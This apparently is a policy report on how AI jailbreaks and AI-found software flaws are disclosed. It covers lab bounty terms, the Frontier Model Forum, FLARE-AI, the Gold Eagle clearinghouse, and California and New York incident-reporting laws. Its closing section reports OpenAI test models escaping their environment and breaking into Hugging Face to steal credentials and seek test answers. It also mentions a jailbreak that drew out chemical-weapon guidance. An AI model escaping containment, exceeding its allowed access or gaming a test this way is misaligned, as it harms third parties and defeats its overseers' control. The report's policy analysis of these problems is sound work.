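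Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

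Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill out a form explaining why the content is illegal in the user's country. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. The thumbs-down brought no acknowledgement, and Google states on the form that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Both tools are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to describe the method that produced it, which Google's engineers would need to reproduce and block the failure.

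### When one jailbreak works on several models

Companies train their models on similar text and with similar safety methods, so a jailbreak of one model may well work on others. Research involving Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Anyone else could try the same combinations on any model.

Suppose a researcher finds a biology jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Grok and submits it to Anthropic's bounty. Under the programme's terms, she needs Anthropic's consent to disclose it to anyone outside the programme. On a plain reading this includes OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the government, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position on other companies legally ambiguous. Anthropic could fix Claude within days while the same prompt still worked on ChatGPT and Grok. If she had gone to OpenAI first,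 its agreement would have placed the same restriction on telling Anthropic.

The terms allow Anthropic itself to share or publish whatever researchers submit, so it could warn its competitors the same day. It may want to, since a disaster involving any chatbot would hurt the whole industry. But the other companies then depend on a rival to tell them.

Anthropic says in its general bounty policy that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations and that it will never try to stop them. The Fable 5 programme gives researchers the same freedom for hacking jailbreaks. Anthropic could improve its biology agreement by adding the sentence from its bounty policy, and could still forbid public disclosure.

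Attackers could use a jailbreak that is published before it is fixed, which justifies a temporary embargo, as in coordinated disclosure. For flaws that Anthropic finds in other makers' software, its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets general targets of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others before the company shares the details. Both are shorter than the limit it gave makers for flaws found by Mythos Preview. The biology bounty sets no end date for secrecy. An old jailbreak can remain dangerous if it works on a model whose developer never heard of it, but this is also a reason to tell that developer.

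Indefinite secrecy may also drive away good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign a similar agreement for ordinary software flaws, especially when they might not be paid. They also quote a Hacker News commenter with an interest in the field who found OpenAI's agreement "a lot to ask". A few online comments are weak evidence of how many researchers stay away. But those who do can still publish jailbreaks on social media, where attackers will see them as soon as the companies do.

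### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share:

- flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
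- threats, such as information about people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- worrying capabilities, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

The Forum limited the agreement to large risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear would not count. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

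The Frontier Model Forum first reported on the results in February 2026. According to its *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found the details of the agreement's use unclear. The update established that companies share jailbreaks, but not how many, how quickly or whether any company repaired a model as a result. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists no later progress report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish figures on how much they use the channel.

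The agreement could solve the researcher's problem with ChatGPT, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, but not with Grok, because SpaceXAI is not a member. In February the Forum planned to test sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers. An outside researcher has no right to submit a report or learn what happened to it, and members do not have to pass reports on.

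Companies are also unsure what they may lawfully share. In June Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on the limits set by antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given the government. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, the Forum warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. A company's lawyers might advise against sending a competitor an informal warning if they feared it would count as a formal incident report.

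### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Its developers studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The paper *FLARE-AI* reports that every company and watchdog group has its own form, asks for different information and rarely shares what it receives. Someone who finds a flaw in five models may have to fill out five forms. FLARE-AI asks for the information once and is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs it.

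One of its connections is to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team then review the report. If it deserves action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on their models. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish notes for users. Most jailbreaks would probably not qualify for a CVE number under the current rules, so the notes may be more useful.

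This would work much better than a bounty for a jailbreak that affects several models, because CERT/CC does not compete with the developers and none of them can stop it from telling the others. But CERT/CC cannot force a developer to respond, and the tool is new. At the launch, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that they could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

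FLARE-AI carries out part of an older plan. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper in which 34 authors called for better protection for researchers, a common reporting system and a "Disclosure Coordination Center". Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes the center as a public clearinghouse of known flaws and of what developers are doing about them.

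### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would follow each jailbreak from the first report to publication:

1. It takes in reports on released models all year, from users as well as researchers. It checks who the submitters are and has them sign a limited confidentiality agreement.
2. It grades each jailbreak on a standard scale that all the frontier companies have helped to write. Outside specialists check whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
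3. It tells all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time and sets an embargo long enough for a repair. It also helps the companies share their solutions, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
4. After the embargo it pays the researcher from a fund supplied by the companies and helps the researcher publish. It also publishes how many jailbreaks each model has had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

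CERT/CC could already do much of the first and third jobs if enough developers accepted its reports. Grading would be harder because the draft CJS scale covers only hacking, so biology would need its own scale. Nobody yet pays for jailbreaks on behalf of the whole industry, and Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, is for software vulnerabilities.

The statistics would fill a large gap, since the public now has to rely on what each company chooses to reveal. But they could also mislead, because a company that invites thousands of people to attack its model will probably record more jailbreaks than one that discourages testing, even if the first company's model is safer. Comparing how quickly companies fix serious jailbreaks would be fairer than comparing how many jailbreaks they record.

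Until such a body exists, the two want each company to publish its grading criteria and narrow its confidentiality agreements. Researchers could then tell governments and other affected companies about a jailbreak, and describe it publicly in general terms once the company has fixed it or an agreed period has passed. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. They also ask for programmes that run all year, which Anthropic and OpenAI already have for biology.

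These changes would take little effort, and a company could make them without waiting for its competitors. The narrower agreements would help most because they would remove the main obstacle to reporting a jailbreak that affects several models.

### Leaks, liability and repairs

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks that companies had not yet fixed, and a thief or a careless employee could release them all at once. Vetting and embargoes reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it. The Forum's members already collect jailbreaks and share them with each other, however, so the danger already exists. Secrecy also stops protecting people once attackers find the same jailbreak themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and note that someone who finds a jailbreak and has no legitimate buyer may sell it to criminals.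 The risk of leaks justifies giving few people access to the jailbreaks, but it is a weak argument against having a clearinghouse at all.

Companies may also fear that if someone uses a jailbreak to cause harm, the victims could use an earlier written report to show that the company knew about the problem and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that legal scholars raised this concern in 2024, and they suspect it helps explain why some reports get no answer. They have no direct evidence of this, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

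Ignoring a report is a poor defence, because the researcher still has a copy and can prove when it was sent. A court might well be harsher on a company that ignored a warning about chemical weapons than on one that tried to repair the model but was slow. Fear of liability gives companies a stronger reason not to invite reports than to ignore them, since a company without a reporting programme will receive fewer warnings. Better forms and fairer grading would not remove that incentive, so legislators might have to, for instance by protecting companies that act promptly on reports.

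Jailbreaks are also generally harder to repair than software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic acknowledged on June 30, and some may remain unfixed for a long time. A fixed deadline like CERT/CC's 45 days might force a clearinghouse to publish a jailbreak that still worked. This could be worse than publishing an unpatched software flaw, because users of faulty software can often switch off the affected feature, while only the provider can change a hosted model.

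The narrower agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would partly solve this. Researchers could describe the method in general terms after the deadline but would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret. A skilled attacker might still reconstruct the method from the description, so the clearinghouse would need the power to extend an embargo in the worst cases. Fixes also reach users of hosted models faster than users of ordinary software. When the provider improves a classifier, every user gets it immediately, whereas software users may take months to install a patch. Neither point applies to downloaded models, because the developer cannot update those copies.

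Google argues against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that reports through its products are a better source of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The Amazon case gives each side some support, because Anthropic blocked the researchers' technique almost completely within three weeks, but the fix caused more false alarms.

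A repair may be slow or incomplete for the reasons Google gives, but the company can't begin one until it learns of the jailbreak. Google has signed the Forum's agreement, which lets competitors send it jailbreaks directly, while an outside researcher with the same information has to use the thumbs-down button or the legal form.

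## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI

In July 2026 the US government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. The United States has no such clearinghouse for jailbreaks. President Trump ordered Gold Eagle in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which also invites developers to show the government new models before release. Participation is voluntary, and by early December there were no published figures on what it had achieved.

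### The order and the launch

Section 2(d), as the Federal Register printed it, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with willing AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It was to do three jobs:

- coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, so that participants do not waste effort searching the same code;
- discover vulnerabilities and check that they are real;
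- decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches.

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. CISA already ran the federal programme for coordinated disclosure. The Defense Department includes the NSA, which the Treasury must consult under the order.

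The Treasury is an unusual choice to manage software repairs, but large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money. As of the day after the launch, officials had not said which agency would run daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

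Gold Eagle relies on VINCE, the system that CERT/CC has used since 2020 to coordinate repairs. (Some news reports call it "VINTS", probably because reporters misheard the name on a press call.) CERT/CC belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the Defense Department sponsors. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that this might reassure companies because such a centre must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, and generally may not compete with private industry. A software maker can therefore show CERT/CC an embarrassing flaw without helping a competitor.

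Anyone may report a flaw through VINCE. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) infers from the order that three kinds of participant would be more closely involved: AI companies and others that use models to search for flaws, software makers that write patches, and infrastructure operators that install them. The White House's launch statement (2026) mentions open-source partners and infrastructure companies but doesn't name any.

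### One flaw's route through the system

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks an AI model to examine a free software library that opens image files. The model finds that a specially crafted image lets an attacker take over the computer. Officials have described the process only in outline, but the case would probably go like this:

1. **Submission.** The engineer reports the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attack needs and any special tools the finder used. It recommends including a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. The engineer may use a pseudonym.
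2. **Removal of duplicates.** Another bank may have pointed the same model at the same library and found the same flaw. Gold Eagle's software should combine the two reports, so that the library's maintainer does not have to read both.
3. **Validation.** Someone confirms that the flaw exists and that an attacker could use it. AI models sometimes write convincing reports of flaws that are not there.
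4. **Ranking.** Engineers from industry and government decide how urgent the repair is. CERT/CC and CISA already use the SSVC decision tree for this.
5. **Notice to the maintainer.** A coordinator opens a case on the disclosure platform and invites the maintainer, who may be a single volunteer. Makers of products that contain the library can join the case too.
6. **Patch.** The maintainer writes a repair, perhaps with help from Gold Eagle's engineers. The clearinghouse cannot order anyone to fix anything.
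7. **Warning to operators.** Hospitals, utilities and banks learn which of their systems contain the library and what to install. Those that can't install the patch need advice on reducing the risk in another way, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet.

The last stage was incomplete at launch. A senior official said administrators were still building a way to tell those affected about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Mayer Brown noted that the government had not said how long participants would know about a flaw before everyone else. A bank in the programme might be able to protect itself weeks before a hospital outside it.

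Law firms disagree about whether reports go first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. Steptoe says they enter through VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle for sorting. K&L Gates says Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. CISA's later guidance fits K&L Gates's account better. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley quotes CISA as telling people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", while Gold Eagle handles AI reports in bulk. Under that guidance, an engineer with one flaw would start at VINCE, and a company with 5,000 findings from a week of scanning would start at Gold Eagle.

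### What a provider supplies, and whether jailbreaks count

No published rule specifies what an AI provider must supply when it joins. Mayer Brown listed participants' commitments among the details missing in late July. In principle, a provider could contribute reports of flaws its models have found, access to the models, or computing power for scanning. Officials have confirmed only model access, telling reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos. Anthropic promised on June 30 to join but did not say how many reports or how much computing power it would supply.

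Gold Eagle does not appear to cover jailbreaks. Section 2(d) covers only "software vulnerabilities", and CISA's descriptions concern flaws that people find with AI, not flaws in an AI model's safeguards. The disclosure platform is also meant for flaws that may receive a CVE number, which rules out most jailbreaks. CERT/CC can still accept jailbreak reports through FLARE-AI, a separate service.

It is not always obvious what qualifies. A flaw in the software that runs a chatbot, such as one that exposes other users' conversations, is an ordinary software vulnerability and would qualify. A jailbreak that makes the chatbot explain how to attack a bank would not, although any new flaw it revealed in the bank's software would. The Amazon case would have given the clearinghouse little new information about software flaws, because the researchers already knew about them.

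Companies that report flaws take a legal risk. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. As with jailbreaks, a written report is evidence of what the company knew and when. Early warning is most valuable when a flaw has no fix yet, but Shane Barney, a former government security chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that this is when companies may hesitate most.

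The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main protection for companies that share information about threats. If they meet its conditions, the law shields them from liability and antitrust claims for sharing and exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests. K&L Gates warned that companies should not assume that sending a report to a university's platform counts as sharing it with the government. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, 11 weeks after the launch. A senior official said that without renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged".

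Individual researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But any administration can change that policy, and it does not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions.

### Results to December 2026

The launch statement said that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. The public still does not know how many reports have arrived, how many were duplicates or false, how long patches take, or how many companies take part. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who read the Amazon paper, urged the government to record repair rates and times before the programme grew. Without that baseline, good figures next year will not show whether Gold Eagle sped up repairs or software makers were getting faster anyway.

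The clearest change since the summer is the platform VINCE-NT ("New Technology"), which CISA launched on September 17 and hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA promised more automated publication of warnings, better ranking and more detailed case statistics. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) also lists support for cases with many parties as an improvement, which matters when hundreds of products contain the same library. The statistics are for CISA's own staff, and the agency has not promised to publish them.

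Since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, while CERT/CC keeps the older portal for people who want to contact it directly. Gold Eagle's cases have presumably moved to VINCE-NT too. A government agency now hosts the platform, which weakens K&L Gates' argument that an independent research centre would be the custodian of companies' secrets. But a company that submits a flaw there can more easily argue that it has shared the flaw with the government, as the 2015 law requires.

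CISA also stopped publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities in September. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, reports that the agency wanted to help companies work out which flaws matter amid an "AI-fueled avalanche" of bug reports. Gold Eagle is meant to solve this problem, but CISA's change is not evidence that Gold Eagle is succeeding.

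### Finding outruns fixing

Moussouris's main criticism, in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, is that the clearinghouse speeds up the wrong part of the process. She argues that finding bugs was never the bottleneck, and that people still do most of the checking and fixing. She cites Anthropic's own record of the flaws its models have found. She writes that 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs the company had reported were patched, but gives the number as 27 in the next sentence. Both figures are under 7% of the total.

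Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, disagrees about validation. He told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about it were "probably a bit outdated", because companies have learned to use Mythos and similar models to separate real flaws from invented ones. Both views may be right about different users, since a large company with Mythos can filter its findings before sending them, while an amateur with a free chatbot may not bother. But filtering doesn't help with repairs, and if AI makes more of the reports correct, maintainers will have more real flaws to fix.

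Moussouris nevertheless thinks a well-run clearinghouse could help by checking reports and removing duplicates before maintainers see them. If 20 companies report the same flaw, maintainers waste time reading 19 of the reports. The benefit will be smaller if most finders keep reporting flaws directly to maintainers, as Lorenc expects.

Money is a related problem. The large number of AI-generated reports is much harder on open-source projects than on companies like Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). A White House official promised the administration's "full support" for open-source maintainers, but the launch statement offers them no money. Under Section 2(e) of the order, the White House budget office had 30 days to look for grant money, but the grants were for applicants developing AI that *detects* vulnerabilities.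 More such grants would lengthen the queue of repairs. Moussouris would rather fund maintainers directly, require companies to spend a share of their profits from closed software on the open-source code they use, and consider making commercial software makers liable for flaws. The first would help soonest, because the other two need legislation that companies would probably fight.

Officials also promised more than a voluntary programme can deliver. They described patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of a "wartime footing". A month later CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, as software that takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. It said Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts. Moussouris pointed out that the clearinghouse can coordinate scanning only among its participants, while other researchers will keep scanning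 whatever they like. She thought a more realistic goal was to keep government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

A single national ranking has limits too. Moussouris argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive on repairs depend on the organisation. A flaw in medical scanner software is urgent for a hospital but irrelevant to a bank. But the government may know which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and which industries they are targeting. It could share that knowledge and let each organisation set its own order of repairs.

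Private companies had already started three similar programmes. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure for open-source software, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard's Athena has backers including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat sell repairs through Lightwell. Alex Stamos, who organised the June letter against the export controls, sees no need for the government to add another. He would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships since Congress gave it the job of warning people about vulnerabilities. CISA's takeover of the disclosure platform is a step in that direction, but it will need enough analysts. In August Moussouris warned that CERT/CC had too few for a programme of this size, and that reports might wait weeks or months.

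### A store of unpatched flaws

A clearinghouse full of unpatched flaws is an obvious target. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Slow repairs make the clearinghouse more dangerous as well as less useful, because the average number of flaws waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average wait. If 1,000 valid flaws arrived every week and each took 12 weeks to patch, a thief could find about 12,000. Cutting the wait to two weeks would leave about 2,000.

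CERT/CC has held unpatched flaws for decades, and Anthropic keeps a large collection of its own, as the government could point out. But Gold Eagle's collection would be worth more to a foreign intelligence service, because it is supposed to be far larger and to concentrate on software that essential services use. The government's security record is also a concern. Moussouris cites an incident in which CISA's passwords for Amazon's cloud service were publicly visible on a code-sharing site for six months. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that financial regulators testified to Congress on December 1 after the breach of a Treasury system. There is no public evidence that the breach involved Gold Eagle.

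Gold Eagle could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting each proof of concept once someone has validated the flaw and by letting each participant see only flaws in its own software. Officials have not said whether it does either.

### What a government does with flaws it learns of first

The government might also want to use the flaws itself. An intelligence agency can use a vulnerability that nobody else knows about to break into computers that their owners think are secure. The heise article *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that the executive order does not require officials to disclose the flaws publicly, and concludes that the NSA and other agencies will end up controlling them.

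The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the current charter in 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, it notifies the other agencies with an interest. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against how many people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. If they can't agree, a board with members from security, intelligence and civilian departments decides. The charter favours disclosure in most cases and calls for a yearly review of any flaw the government keeps secret. The NSA, which perhaps has the most to gain from secrecy, provides the secretariat.

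The public sees little of the outcome. In its first unclassified summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. The government had considered ten of these in earlier years, so officials do sometimes release a flaw after holding it back. The summary omitted the number of flaws they kept, so outsiders cannot tell whether disclosure is the norm.

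The charter exempts flaws found through security research that officials intend to disclose quickly. The bank engineer's report should qualify, because she sent it in to get the library repaired. Flaws that Gold Eagle's own staff find with Mythos are less certain to qualify. Officials could treat them as security research and tell the software's maker at once, or put them through the process and perhaps keep some secret. The order does not mention the process or set a deadline for telling the maker. heise is therefore right that the order leaves room for secrecy, but its prediction goes too far, since officials opened the clearinghouse to get flaws repaired and have said nothing about withholding any.

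AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. If others have a 2% chance of finding it each month, there is a 78% chance that only the government knows about it after a year. If better models raise the monthly chance to 10%, the 78% falls to 28%. A competitor's model may find a flaw within months of Mythos being able to find it, and American hospitals and banks would then be exposed.

Chinese law gives the government a much stronger claim to information about new flaws. Under a rule in force since September 2021, companies that make networked products must report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rule also restricts publication before a patch exists and forbids people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota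 Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports sent to the ministry reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that also runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of unpatched flaws, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

China's response to the Log4Shell flaw shows how seriously it takes early reporting. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found the flaw in 2021 and followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by telling the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The ministry nevertheless suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

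An American company can still report a flaw to the software's maker without telling the government. The European Union also requires makers to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic has less freedom than most American companies because joining the clearinghouse is one of its June 30 commitments, and it risks renewed export controls if it breaks them. If other providers had to make the same commitment, the government would learn early of many of the flaws that the best models find, as China's government does under its rule. It would then matter much more that the government publish how many flaws it keeps and for how long.

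## Incident-reporting laws in California and New York, and the model intrusions of 2026

Gold Eagle is voluntary, but California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report the most serious incidents to a state office. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. A California official later said that the break-in was not serious enough for the law to require a report.

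### Who must report, and what counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define the companies they cover in the same way. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the states can fine only the large ones for failing to do so.

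The threshold depends on how much computing power went into a model rather than on its capabilities, so a company that trained an equally capable model with less computing power could stay below it and have no duty to report. SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

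Both laws use the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

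A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

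The laws differ more in their procedures:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did |
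| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | Exempt from public-records requests; the office may pass reports to other government bodies |
| Annual summary for the governor and legislature | Anonymised, from 2027 | Anonymised, from 2028 |
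| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and can also start earlier. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished investigating. Under the RAISE Act, the 72 hours begin once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident happened, even if it is still investigating.

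Under both laws, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, all of which could fit in a paragraph. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but does not have to. New York's office can add requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident, while SB 53 gives Cal OES no such general power.

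Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries might alert officials to a dangerous unreleased model even if it has never caused an incident.

The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest "large" developer. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but cut them when it revised the law to resemble California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the California attorney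 general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Jailbreaks that have caused no harm

Neither state requires a developer to report a harmless jailbreak. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a person manipulates the model. Anthropic would therefore not have had to report the Amazon researchers' finding, or even a universal jailbreak that a researcher found and kept secret.

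Some jailbreaks that hurt people may also fall outside the laws' reporting requirements. Suppose a criminal used a jailbroken model to plan a poisoning that killed five people. The harm would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk, and the developer or user has probably not lost control of a model that does exactly what its user wants. The developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the incident.

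Anthropic's June 30 promise to tell federal officials about significant jailbreaks thus goes well beyond what state law requires. The state laws are more useful when a model itself does something dangerous, although the events of July showed that they do not cover many of those incidents either.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the main threats to these laws are a court ruling or an act of Congress.

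The order has not stopped states from regulating frontier AI. Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), advised California in November on how to implement SB 53.

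California and New York also prepared for a possible federal reporting rule. Each state's office may let developers follow the federal rule instead of the state's if it is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of every report, but California would not, so Cal OES could learn less than it does now.

### Who learned of the intrusions, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped from the test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test.

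Most of what the public knows about the timing comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had detected and stopped the intrusion earlier that week but did not know who was behind it.
- On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
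- On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its own network. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.
- On July 21 OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

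The victim therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took a week to learn what its models had done. It had missed earlier warnings. On May 26 an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet when it should not have. On June 27 staff traced an alert to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server, and took the server offline. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on July 7. In August it conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

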